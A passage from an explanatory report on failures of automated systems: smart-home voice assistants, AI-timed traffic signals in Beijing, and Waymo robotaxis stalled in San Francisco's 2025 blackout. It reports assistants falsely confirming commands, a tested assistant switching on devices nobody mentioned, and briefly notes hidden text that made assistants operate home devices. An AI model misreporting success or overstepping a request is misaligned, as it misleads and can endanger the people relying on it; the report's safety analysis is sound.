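The lost time matters most for heating. In the example room from the previous section, at 20 °C with freezing weather outside, the heating switches off for the night and a resident who cannot easily get out of bed asks the assistant to turn it back on. If the assistant gives an error message, the resident can phone somebody while the room is still at 19 or 20 °C. If it says nothing, the resident will probably try again. If it says "done" when the heating is still off, the resident may go to sleep, and eight hours later the room will be at about 9 °C.

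A fault that Google fixed in late October could have had a similar effect. According to *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026), it set the alarm volume to zero. An alarm could therefore go off on time without waking anyone.

The phone app is not always a reliable backup. In early October, some users could not change the colour of their lights by voice, in the app or through routines. Google has since released a fix, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Home can once again change smart light colors for you*.

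### A dead thermostat and an overheated bed

Nest thermostats failed more seriously in January 2016, long before they were linked to language models. A software update sent out in December contained a bug that drained the battery in some thermostats and shut them down, leaving homes cold in the middle of winter. In July 2026, owners lost only one way of adjusting the heating. Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers told the *New York Times* that the 2016 bug had taken about two weeks to appear. Some owners had to recharge and restart their thermostats by hand. The bug was a regression, meaning that a software change broke something that had worked before.

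In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted home products from several makers. Amazon's own Alexa assistant and Ring cameras stopped working for many users. Some owners of Eight Sleep beds, which heat and cool the mattress, said their beds were stuck at a high temperature or in a raised position. Eight Sleep then added a way to control the beds over Bluetooth when its servers are unreachable. A household that buys from several brands can still depend on a single cloud provider, and a heated bed has no safe fallback if its temperature can only be lowered through a remote server.

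### Success rates in simulated homes

Nobody knows how often such failures happen. Product-safety law can require a manufacturer to report a dangerous product, but no public body collects reports of ordinary home automation failures. The public record consists mostly of complaints on forums and outage trackers. Early in the August outage, the tracker Downdetector had received more than 200 reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is Google Home not working?* (2026). This figure includes only people who complained, and there is no count of the homes affected or the commands that failed.

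Benchmarks do give rates, but for simulated homes. *SMH-Bench* tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. *SynthDCB* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,560 tasks in simulated homes, cars and phones, of which 1,281 were set in homes. *AdaHome* (2026) used a setting with 12 devices to test small models that can run inside the home.

| Benchmark | System | Tasks completed |
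|---|---|---|
| *SMH-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% overall; 94.0% of simple commands; 64.0% of automations |
| Zhu and colleagues, home tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 22 | 86.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, home tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 79.2% |
| Zhu and colleagues, home tasks | Six small open models | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| *AdaHome* | Its own assistant, with a small local model | 86.7% of direct commands |

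The low score for automations matters because an automation is a standing rule, such as turning on the stair lights whenever a sensor detects movement, so a mistake in it recurs until somebody notices. *SimuHome* (2025), an earlier benchmark with 600 scenarios, also found that coordinating actions over time made tasks harder. GPT-4.1, one of the better models tested, took up to 30 seconds to respond.

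GPT-6 Astra's success rate also fell by 36.3 percentage points when Zhu and colleagues replaced exact instructions with vague ones like "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer". Some of this drop was unavoidable, since the test expected a particular brightness that the request no longer stated. But people do talk like this at home, and Google suggests asking Gemini to make the living room "a little warmer".

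A failed benchmark task is not necessarily dangerous. On questions that asked for a list, GPT-6 Astra scored only 4.3%, but 129 of its 132 failed attempts contained the correct list and an unnecessary extra answer. More worryingly, a rival system that *AdaHome* tested over-interpreted plain instructions and switched on devices that nobody had mentioned, with a false positive rate of 37.8%. *Trail* (2026), which also concerns assistants that run locally, counts a request as correct only if every part is correct, because one wrong part can cause a change in the home that the user never asked for.

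None of these figures measures how often Gemini for Home succeeds. Google's release notes do not specify which version of Gemini 3.1 the product uses, and Google adds its own software around the model. Everyday commands are also easier than many benchmark tasks, which would make real use more reliable. But the benchmarks mostly test the language model and the tool call, using simulated devices rather than real servers, Wi-Fi and batteries. *HomeBench* (2025) passes a model if it writes the correct commands. An assistant with the September watch fault could therefore pass if its commands were correct but did not reach the device. *SMH-Bench* is stricter and checks the final state of the simulated home, including whether unrelated devices stayed unchanged.

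### Safeguards for heating and locks

Zhu and colleagues warn that good results in their simulator do not show that a model is ready to control real devices, and they say that locks and heating in particular need additional safeguards. Several of these safeguards can be fairly simple.

Local control removes the dependence on distant servers. In November 2025 Google began letting Android users control some lights, plugs and switches directly over the home network if the devices support Matter, an industry standard for connecting home products. That first version did not include thermostats or locks. During an outage, wall switches and thermostat dials work without a model, and a small language model in the home could keep basic voice commands working too, though the results above suggest it would have to be built for a narrow set of commands.

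A thermostat can also enforce fixed temperature limits itself, whatever command it receives. If it accepts only targets between 16 and 24 °C, a misheard "30" has no effect. It should also switch the heating on when the measured room temperature falls below the lower limit. Neither limit would have helped in 2016, when the thermostat itself had stopped working. Protecting against that failure requires a separate, simple thermostat with its own power supply.

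Because an assistant can falsely report success, it should read back the device's state before confirming that a command has worked. The reading has to come from the device, because a server's record may only show the last command sent. If the thermostat does not respond, the assistant should say that it has no confirmation. Even a correct reading only proves that the target temperature has changed, not that the room has reached it. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish setting an air conditioner to 22 °C from getting the bedroom to 22 °C by ten o'clock. In the example room, a working heater would raise the temperature from 15 °C to about 16.4 °C in the first hour, so the assistant could check again after an hour and warn the resident if the room had not warmed.

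For locks and large changes in heating, the assistant can ask a question such as "Set the bedroom to 28 degrees?" before it acts, so the person can catch a misheard number or the wrong room. This also offers some protection against manipulation, since researchers showed in 2025 that text hidden in material an assistant reads could make it operate home devices. But people who have to confirm every lamp will soon say yes without listening, so these questions are best kept for actions that could do harm. A command can still get lost after the person confirms it, so the assistant also needs to read back the result.

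Since May 2026, users of Gemini for Home have been able to have a camera trigger other devices when it recognises an event, such as children walking up to the door. If the camera software misreads the scene, the devices act on the mistake without asking anyone, and the house may be empty. In January 2026, Google let automations arm a security system but not disarm one. A similar restriction would make sense for locks, so that automations could lock a door but only a person could unlock it.

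## Traffic signals that retime themselves: Beijing and the experiments behind the idea

A traffic signal has fewer options than a home assistant because it sets only which movements get a green light and for how long. But it divides limited time among many road users, so a shorter wait on one street usually means a longer one on another. In 2026 Beijing introduced AI signal timing at about 180 junctions. News reports describe large gains in traffic flow but give no crash figures for these junctions. Most of the evidence on how learned signal control fails comes from simulations.

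### Cycle, phase and green split

A phase is a set of traffic movements that get a green light together, such as all north–south traffic. A cycle is one full run through the phases, and the green split is the share of green time each phase gets.

Take a junction with two phases, one lane in each direction and a cycle of 90 seconds. Each change of phase costs about 5 seconds, while the lights turn yellow and then red on all sides so that the junction can empty. That leaves 80 seconds of green. A queue moves off at roughly one car every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour, so a lane with *g* seconds of green per cycle can carry at most

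1,800 × *g*/90 cars an hour.

Suppose 600 cars an hour arrive in the busier north–south lane and 300 in the busier east–west lane. Splitting 80 seconds of green time in the same proportion gives 53 and 27 seconds, enough for 1,060 and 540 cars an hour. Then a football match ends, and east–west arrivals rise to 700 an hour. The east–west queue now grows by 160 cars an hour, while the north–south green could carry 460 more cars an hour than arrive. A split of 37 and 43 seconds would handle both flows.

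A fixed-time signal cannot make this change. Engineers count the traffic and work out a plan for each part of the day, and the signal repeats those plans until the next count. A detector-driven signal can make the change in part. Sensors, often wire loops under the road surface, detect approaching vehicles, and the controller extends the green while they keep coming, up to a maximum. It can also skip a phase when nobody is waiting. However, it usually does not adjust for whether the next street has room for the cars it releases.

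Network-wide systems coordinate neighbouring junctions. If two junctions are 500 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, the second light should turn green 36 seconds after the first, so that drivers meet a "green wave". SCOOT, which British government researchers began developing in the 1970s, predicts queues from upstream detectors and shifts the timings by a few seconds at a time. SCATS, developed in Sydney in the same decade, measures how fully traffic uses each green. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, plans the greens separately at each junction and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of how many cars will arrive. Mirjalili (2026) reports in *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* that Surtrac's pilot cut travel time by 25% and waiting by 40%.

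### What Beijing installed

The first of the 2026 systems covers 19 junctions in Haidian, a district in north-west Beijing. According to *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (Beijing Daily 北京日报, 2026), cameras and other sensors track vehicles and pedestrians through each junction, and software combines their paths into a three-dimensional model. A large AI model then analyses flows, queues and congestion, and can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. When a junction is congested, the system extends the green light by 1 to 15 seconds.

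The 15-second ceiling limits the harm from one wrong reading. It would also be nearly enough after the football match, when the ideal split needed 16 more seconds of east–west green. It is less clear where the extra seconds come from. North–south traffic loses them if the cycle stays at 90 seconds, but a longer cycle means a longer wait for everyone who has just missed a green.

The second system has run since June at 62 junctions in Chaoyang, in the east of the city. Most are along Chaoyang Road or in the Wangjing area. Beijing Daily (北京日报, 2026), in *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半*, describes five software agents from the contractor China TransInfo, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. They use navigation data, roadside video and road maps. The diagnosing agent looks for more than 30 kinds of traffic event, including queues that spill back into the previous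 junction. If many cars are still waiting when a green light ends, the junctions upstream release their traffic in batches. The system completes a round of checks every 15 to 20 minutes. Police officers used to do this work by reading reports junction by junction.

On 16 November the map service Amap started a third system at nearly 100 junctions on minor roads in Chaoyang and Fengtai. It estimates traffic from Amap's own data and proposes new timings, which the traffic authority applies. An Amap engineer told People's Daily Online that the system adjusts the timings about every 15 minutes outside rush hours and more often at peak times (*北京のクラウド制御型信号機、最適な信号時間をスマートに算出*, 人民網, 2026). More than 400 junctions in Tongzhou switched in May to timing based on detectors mounted on the signal poles, according to the same article.

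### Who measured the gains, and against what

| Junctions | Reported change | Source of the figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haidian, 13 of the 19 | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Not named | Before the AI system, dates not given |
| Chaoyang, 62 | Delay at main junctions down more than 15% on average and 30% at most; stops on the main road down 25.2% | "Monitoring", by whom not stated | Before the AI system, dates not given |
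| Chaoyang and Fengtai, nearly 100 | Stopped time down 19.4%, "efficiency" up 19% | "Measured data", by whom not stated | Before the launch, dates not given |

None of the reports names an independent evaluator. The last row covers at most nine days of data, because People's Daily Online published it on 25 November. The Chaoyang figures appeared on 26 August, so the period with the new system included the school holidays, when traffic in many cities is lighter.

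A fairer test would also measure delay at similar junctions that kept their old timings. Suppose average delay falls from 60 to 51 seconds under the new system, or 15%. If delay at the comparison junctions falls from 60 to 54 seconds over the same weeks, only 3 of the 9 seconds saved, or 5% of the original delay, are due to the software. Beijing's real gains may be larger than that, but the published figures are not enough to show whether they are.

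The size of the improvement also depends on what is measured. On a round trip along Chaoyang Road outside rush hours, a driver passes 58 signals and now stops seven or eight times, down from 18 or 19. That fall of about 60% is much larger than the 25.2% that Beijing Daily gives for stops on the main road after the green wave came into use. The newspaper does not explain the difference. The larger figure covers only light traffic, when a green wave is easiest to arrange. Drivers on the main road benefit most from a green wave, and anyone who has to cross that road may wait longer. All the published gains are for vehicles, and none of the reports gives waiting times for pedestrians or separate figures for side streets.

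Beijing News Radio (北京新闻广播, 2026) reported zero fatal accidents at 100 key junctions across Beijing in the first half of the year, but did not attribute this to AI. The headline, *北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故*, could suggest a link because it puts AI-managed lights next to the accident figure. The item mentions the figure together with helmet use among riders, which had reached 95%. Deaths at any single junction are also rare enough that six months without one would be weak evidence of improved safety.

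A 30% fall in accidents, from the same week, occurred at a junction at Changchun Street that the city had physically redesigned. Workers removed a lane that ran against the traffic, widened the cycle lane and improved the left-turn signals, according to Beijing Daily's website (京报网, 2026) in *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善*. For the 13 Haidian junctions, the same article reports only that travel had clearly improved.

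### Green Light: suggestions for city engineers

Google Research takes a more cautious approach with *Green Light*, which suggests signal timings but does not control the lights. It infers a signal's cycle, green split and coordination from the movements of Google Maps users, then looks for better timings. City engineers accept or reject each suggestion on a dashboard, and can enter an accepted one into their existing system in as little as five minutes. Two weeks later, they receive an analysis of its effect. By May 2025 the project covered 18 cities, with 114 junctions in Boston alone, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025).

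Google Research says that, based on early numbers, its suggested changes could reduce stops by up to 30%. This is the company's own estimate and comes from junctions where it had coordinated neighbouring signals. Transport for Greater Manchester, which runs 2,400 signals, monitored its own results. At one junction, the changes brought an average improvement of 9% in the morning peak and 18% in the afternoon peak, as Road Safety GB reports in *Our aim is to make the network run as efficiently and sustainably*.

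In many other cases, Manchester's engineers rejected the suggestions. They told Scientific American, for *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, that they had deliberately timed some signals to favour buses or to discourage drivers from cutting through residential streets. A program that counts stops will classify such signals as badly timed. Reviewing the suggestions let the engineers keep these intentional delays.

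This kind of human review is slow and suits timings that stay in place for months. Amap's arrangement in Beijing also leaves the final step to the authorities. But if 100 junctions each get a new proposal every 15 minutes, officials receive 400 an hour. They could hardly examine each one, so they probably approve most automatically or set general limits in advance.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is a much simpler way to adapt. It needs no forecast and no training, only up-to-date vehicle counts. Pravin Varaiya of the University of California, Berkeley, set it out for road networks in 2013. In its basic form, the controller calculates for each phase

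pressure = cars waiting upstream − cars in the street downstream,

and gives green to the phase with the highest pressure.

Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go north–south and 5 are in the street beyond the junction, so the pressure is 15. Another 20 are waiting to go east–west, but the street beyond already holds 14, so the pressure is only 6. North–south gets the green because its cars have more room beyond the junction, even though the two queues are equally long.

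Varaiya proved that this rule keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any signal timing could, even without information about how much traffic to expect. That makes it attractive for changing conditions. But the proof assumes that every street can hold any number of cars and the counts are correct.

Now suppose the detector in the east–west street beyond the junction fails and reads zero. The calculated east–west pressure jumps from 6 to 20, so the signal turns green for traffic heading into the fuller street. If that street holds at most 16 cars, only two more can enter. The queue behind them drops to 18, and the calculated pressure also drops to 18 because the detector still reads zero. This is more than north–south's 15, so the light stays green for drivers who cannot move. Some may edge into the junction anyway and block north–south traffic as well. The signal changes only when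 north–south pressure rises above 18 or the green reaches its maximum length.

A failed detector on the approach has the opposite effect. If it reads zero, the controller treats the street as empty and may never give it a green. Ordinary detector-driven signals use a crude fallback: they assume that somebody is always waiting wherever a detector has failed. This wastes some green time but keeps every street moving. Max-pressure control needs a count, so engineers would have to supply a plausible one, such as the usual figure for that hour. With 14 in place of the false zero, the controller in the example would again give north–south the green.

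False data can come from people as well as broken equipment, since many newer systems use positions sent by phones or cars. In the example, someone who added ten fake cars to the east–west queue would raise its pressure from 6 to 16 and switch the green light from north–south to east–west. In 2018, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a controller, developed with US government funding, that relied on messages from vehicles. In their simulations, false messages from a single car could make traffic worse than it would have been without the system.

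### Signals that learn in a simulator

Reinforcement learning can also produce a policy for a signal. Müller and Sabatelli (2023) describe a full example in *Bridging the Reality Gap of Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*. Their junction is a simulated copy of one in Lemgo, a town in north-western Germany, with four streets and four pedestrian crossings. For each lane, the controller receives the number of vehicles, the length of the queue and the longest wait. It also receives how long pedestrians have waited at each crossing. It chooses one of eight phases, and the reward at each one-second step is

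−Σ (*a* × pedestrian wait) − Σ (*b* × queue + *c* × vehicle wait),

where the first sum covers the crossings and the second the lanes. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* determine how much a pedestrian's wait counts compared with a driver's. The software trained for 10,000 simulated hours, which is more than a year of continuous traffic.

As in the building trials, a policy that does well in a simulator may do worse outside it. Real drivers leave different gaps than simulated ones, road layouts differ from the map, and sensors miss vehicles. Müller and Sabatelli show a camera image from the Lemgo junction on a rainy night in which the system failed to detect a car.

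They compared two remedies with standard training. Domain randomisation changes the simulated conditions for every training run. Traffic volume varied between 85% and 118% of normal, for instance, and the simulated sensors overlooked up to 6% of vehicles. Meta-learning goes further and looks for a policy that can adapt quickly. From its current parameters θ, the software takes a trial step for each simulated setting,

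θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L measures how badly the policy does in that setting and α is the size of the step. It then adjusts θ so that the policies do well after their steps. To imitate the move to a real street, the researchers trained everything in one traffic simulator and tested it in another, with a different model of driving and a more accurate layout.

| Training | Vehicle wait | Queue | Pedestrian wait |
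|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 206.2 s | 13.7 m | 3.5 s |
| Domain randomisation | 136.6 s | 10.0 m | 3.4 s |
| Meta-learning | 98.3 s | 9.4 m | 4.9 s |

Both remedies helped drivers a great deal. Meta-learning cut vehicle waits by 52% but lengthened pedestrian waits by around 40%. The added pedestrian wait averaged less than two seconds, and the reward function's weights made the overall result an improvement. A report that, like Beijing's, gave figures only for vehicles would have left out the longer pedestrian waits.

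The meta-learned policy was supposed to improve further with five more simulated hours of practice in the new setting. It did at two of the three levels of sensor error, but at the third its total reward fell from −686 to −781. Müller and Sabatelli suggest that faulty sensor readings distorted the reward, which was calculated from the true state of the simulated traffic during the original training.

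Both tests used normal traffic volume. The crowd after the football match would more than double the east–west flow, far beyond the 118% of normal that the randomised training covered. Taschin and colleagues tested another meta-learning controller, MetaLight, on traffic that differed from its training. It did reasonably well under some conditions, but its errors reached 22% under others. They concluded that such methods are often not robust enough to rely on.

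In 2023 Müller and Sabatelli wrote that no signal controller based on reinforcement learning had yet gone into service. The Beijing reports mention large AI models, agents and prediction but not reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how far these experiments apply to the signals there.

### Broken sensors, late lights and changed goals

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. The researchers trained two kinds of learned controller on simulated networks of 1 to 16 signals, based on five places in the United States, Germany and China. They then changed one thing at a time in a second simulator that represented the real world, and performance fell with every type of change.

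Delay harmed performance the most. Many real signals run a countdown before a new phase starts, so the controller's decisions take effect late. The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, and the researchers delayed its effect by 20 to 60 seconds. In 40 seconds of green, 20 cars can leave a single lane, so the queue that led to the decision may be gone before the lights change. Training the controllers with the delay helped much less than one might expect. Software that predicted the traffic at the moment the new phase would begin removed most of the loss, even though it assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the actual delay was as long as 60.

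The researchers also switched off between 5% and 70% of the lane detectors for a whole run. This typically hurt traffic less than any other sensor problem they tried, while sensors that covered only a short stretch of road before the stop line typically hurt it most. Yet for one of the two controllers, even the best remedy for failed detectors often left traffic worse off than no remedy, so a city that adds such software as a precaution could make its signals worse. Across all the sensor problems, methods that estimated the true count when a reading was bad tended to do better than methods that trained the controller to ignore the corruption.

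These are typical results, but a single failure can still matter a lot, as the full street in the max-pressure example shows. Losses were generally largest on congested networks. The quietest network had little loss to recover, and several remedies made things worse there.

Al Rafi and colleagues also trained controllers to move traffic, then scored them on a different mix of goals that gave more weight to emissions, near-collisions or fairness. The controllers always did worse than one trained on the new goal. Only one of three methods for adapting them helped, and the other two produced worse results than leaving the controller unadapted. Manchester's engineers had the same problem with Green Light and solved it by rejecting its suggestion.

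The study covers only vehicles and uses another simulator to represent the real world. It leaves out closed lanes and does not test combined faults, such as a broken detector and a delayed light. A storm could easily cause both at the same time, so the losses on a real street may be larger than the separate tests suggest.

### What the conflict monitor prevents

Most of these failures waste time. The most dangerous signal failure is showing green to two crossing streams of traffic, and engineers do not rely on the timing software to prevent it.

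The first protection is a set of fixed times. A minimum green stops the lights from changing before drivers have reacted. Clearance times, the yellow and the all-red, let the last vehicle leave before the next stream starts. Pedestrians need their own minimum. People's Daily Online illustrates Amap's method with a 100-second cycle that gives 80 seconds to the busy road and 20 to the quiet one when traffic divides 8 to 2. The example leaves out clearance times and gives little time to pedestrians, who cross the busy road while the quiet one has green. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second would need all 20 seconds to cross a 24-metre-wide road, with none left to notice the light and step off the kerb, and a frail person would need longer.

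In Lemgo, a separate piece of software called a logic unit enforces these rules. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) introduced it together with the simulated junction. The unit checks every phase the learned controller requests. If the rules forbid the change, the signal stays in its current phase or moves to the next permitted one. Al Rafi and colleagues found that such rules reduced performance somewhat when a controller had trained without them. Their strictest American-style rules allowed only one phase to follow each phase. The controllers recovered much of the loss when the software replaced a forbidden request with the permitted phase that the controller ranked highest.

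The second protection is a conflict monitor, a physical device that sits in the cabinet beside a signalled junction in the United States and is separate from the computer that times the lights. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps and checks it against a list, set in hardware, of the greens that may appear together. If two conflicting greens have power for more than about half a second, it disconnects the controller and sets the junction to flashing red. Many monitors also trip when a yellow is too short. The device works the same way whether the fault came from a learned policy, a programming error or a short circuit.

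The conflict monitor also limits what an attacker can do. Mirjalili describes American researchers who studied a network of 100 signals, carried out attacks at real junctions and showed that an intruder could freeze the lights or change their timing. He also warns that an attacker might let two directions move at unsafe times. A working conflict monitor should prevent crossing directions from getting a green light together, but the intruder could trip it on purpose and leave one junction after another flashing red.

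Neither protection checks whether the timing is sensible. In the max-pressure example, the junction would be blocked while the east–west light stayed green in front of a full street. The monitor would detect no fault, because only one direction has green and the minimum times are met.

Signal timing that makes drivers on side streets wait too long can pass the same checks. Suppose a controller gives a side street the minimum green of 7 seconds in every 90-second cycle. Three cars get through each time, so the last of 20 waiting cars needs seven cycles, or about ten minutes. If the software is allowed to skip the side street's green, the wait has no upper limit. Engineers can set a maximum wait, but the conflict monitor does not enforce it.

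An ambulance at the back of that queue would wait just as long. Many cities can turn a signal green for an approaching emergency vehicle, which clears a queue of 20 cars in about 40 seconds, but only if the street ahead has room for them. None of the reports on Beijing gives ambulance response times.

When sensors or connections fail, the usual fallback is a fixed timing plan or a police officer. The Beijing News (新京报, 2026) commentary *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* points out that the Chaoyang system depends heavily on sensors and connections. It calls for a plan to return control to people quickly after an equipment failure, extreme weather or a lost connection. Such a plan needs upkeep, because fixed timings from before the AI system become more outdated as traffic changes, and officers who no longer watch the junctions each morning lose practice in running them by hand. A fixed plan also works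 only if the signal still has power.

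## Robotaxis at dark traffic lights: the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, traffic signals went dark across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and stayed there. The cars could cross a junction without working lights, and did so thousands of times that day. But some of them first sent requests for confirmation to Waymo's staff, and by the evening these were arriving faster than the staff could answer.

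### From the fire to the restart

The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers. Smart Cities Dive reported that the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, attributed it to a fire at a substation. Firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that more fire engines could get in, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency (SFMTA) filed the comments with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state.

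In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, and that requests to staff began to rise far above normal at about 5 pm. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Soon afterwards, another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building in Chinatown. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about that car at 5:46 pm. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

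The city received most of its reports of stalled cars between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension of new bookings. Cars already on the road still had to finish their trips and then find somewhere to park or drive back to a depot, often past more dark signals. At 8:24 pm Mawakana told the mayor that all the reported locations were clear. Service resumed on Sunday, except in areas still without power.

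Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", which is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion caused some of these. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), and some of those cars were already parked out of the way. Waymo has not said how long the cars obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company and its regulators can tell how long each stop lasted.

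### What remote assistants do

Waymo's remote assistants answer requests from the cars but do not watch or drive them. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which the system assigns to an available assistant trained for that type of question. Some requests are simple, such as whether the car is clean or empty, while others call for a suggested path around an obstacle. The software can reject the assistant's advice. After replying, the assistant returns to a general pool to take a request from another car. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that an answer takes seconds on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies.

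A moving car can keep driving while it waits for an assistant to reply. At a dark signal, according to Waymo's filing, the cars do not proceed until an assistant has dealt with the request. This is a precaution, because entering the junction at the wrong moment could cause a crash. It works if the reply comes within seconds, but a car that waits ten minutes blocks traffic.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car which simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of SAE's standard rather than level 4. A level 4 system must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. For four years Smith has pushed for the standard to set minimum requirements for an acceptable stopped state.

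Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Markey that a lorry whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's letter describes a similar response when a car loses its connection. On 20 December, however, some cars stayed at the junction while they waited for a slow answer.

### Why the requests piled up

Waymo gave its first full explanation three days after the outage, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Some first requested a "confirmation check", and a spike in these requests created a backlog. The checks dated from early in Waymo's deployment and had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's lawyer told the regulator that the company had designed its cars to favour requesting a check,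 according to the transcript in CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026).

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how quickly its staff could answer them. The following figures are invented, to show how such a queue behaves. Suppose that staff can clear 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. Then a blackout raises the number to 60 a minute for half an hour. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, and a new request has to wait for

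backlog ÷ 40 minutes.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 2 minutes |
| 30, when the surge ends | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 50 | 0 | None |

After four minutes, the wait for new requests is already two minutes, long enough for the stop to count in the CPUC's statistics. The queue takes 20 minutes to clear after the number of requests has returned to normal. The example is exaggerated in one respect, because a waiting car does not send a new request at the next junction, so with 600 cars standing still, fewer new requests would come in.

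This team could handle 40 requests a minute, four times its usual load. If cars needed help independently of one another, at an average of 10 requests a minute, the chance of more than 40 in any given minute would be less than one in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply when a single event causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once. Each car may be no more likely than before to need help at a dark signal, but there are far more dark signals, just as a storm in an earlier example raised the overall error rate by making rare scenes common. A fallback sized for independent failures will therefore fail when one cause affects the whole fleet.

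Waymo's staffing seems vulnerable to this problem. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. A forecast based on ordinary days would not account for a blackout.

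The overload also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent over two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that, at a hearing in March, Waymo blamed the slow answers on the same surge in requests from its cars. The overload that left cars blocking the road therefore also made it harder for dispatchers to report a blocked ambulance.

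### Cars that blocked each other

Photographs and videos from that evening showed robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. A resident of the Mission District told a news agency, in a report carried by Fortune, that five were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Smith suggests that staff may have needed to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He adds that sorting and reassigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

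Suppose five robotaxis are in one lane, each sends its request only when it reaches the front, and every answer takes 15 minutes. The first leaves after 15 minutes and the fifth after 75, although all five requests concern the same signal. If the system applied the first answer to the whole junction, all five could go after 15 minutes. If the cars send their requests while still in line, an assistant may answer the fifth car first, when it cannot move because the other four are in front of it. Waymo has not published which of these methods its system used.

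Mobile networks may have lengthened the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that several experts suspected at first that the outage had cut the cars off from the staff. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) quoted a Waymo spokesperson, who wrote on the Monday after the outage that its "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Waymo's blog post the next day and its January filing mention only the number of requests. A complete loss of connection cannot be the whole explanation, because staff would then have received fewer requests, not more. Patchy coverage could still have slowed each exchange, so that staff cleared fewer requests.

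A power cut can disable mobile masts as well as traffic signals, so it can increase the need for remote help while making that help harder to deliver. The San Francisco blackout also cut power to Waymo's own facilities, so the company began returning some cars to their depot at about 3 pm.

### Human drivers and the gridlock

In a blog post, Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, which is probably correct. Police had to direct traffic by hand, the city advised residents to stay at home, and trains and light rail were also disrupted. The city's emergency line received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day, and the large majority had nothing to do with automated vehicles. SFMTA says it is hard to separate the effects of stranded robotaxis from those of the outage. Nobody counted how often human drivers stood still for two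 minutes that evening, so there is no human figure to compare with Waymo's 1,593 stops.

The city identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The real numbers are probably higher because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports, although videos on social media may have prompted people to report cars they would otherwise have ignored.

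The comparison with human drivers is weakest when a car blocks an emergency vehicle. A driver in the way of an ambulance can usually pull aside when someone shouts. With an empty robotaxi, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and may finally have to get in and move it themselves. Robotaxis also share a queue for remote advice, so one car's hesitation at a dark signal can prolong another's across the city, whereas a hesitant human driver holds up only the cars behind.

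Experts disagree about what Waymo should have done. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, called the event an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company in the article carried by Mass Transit, arguing that the cars could have resolved the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. Both can be right, because the check was safe only while someone could answer promptly.

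### Telling the whole fleet

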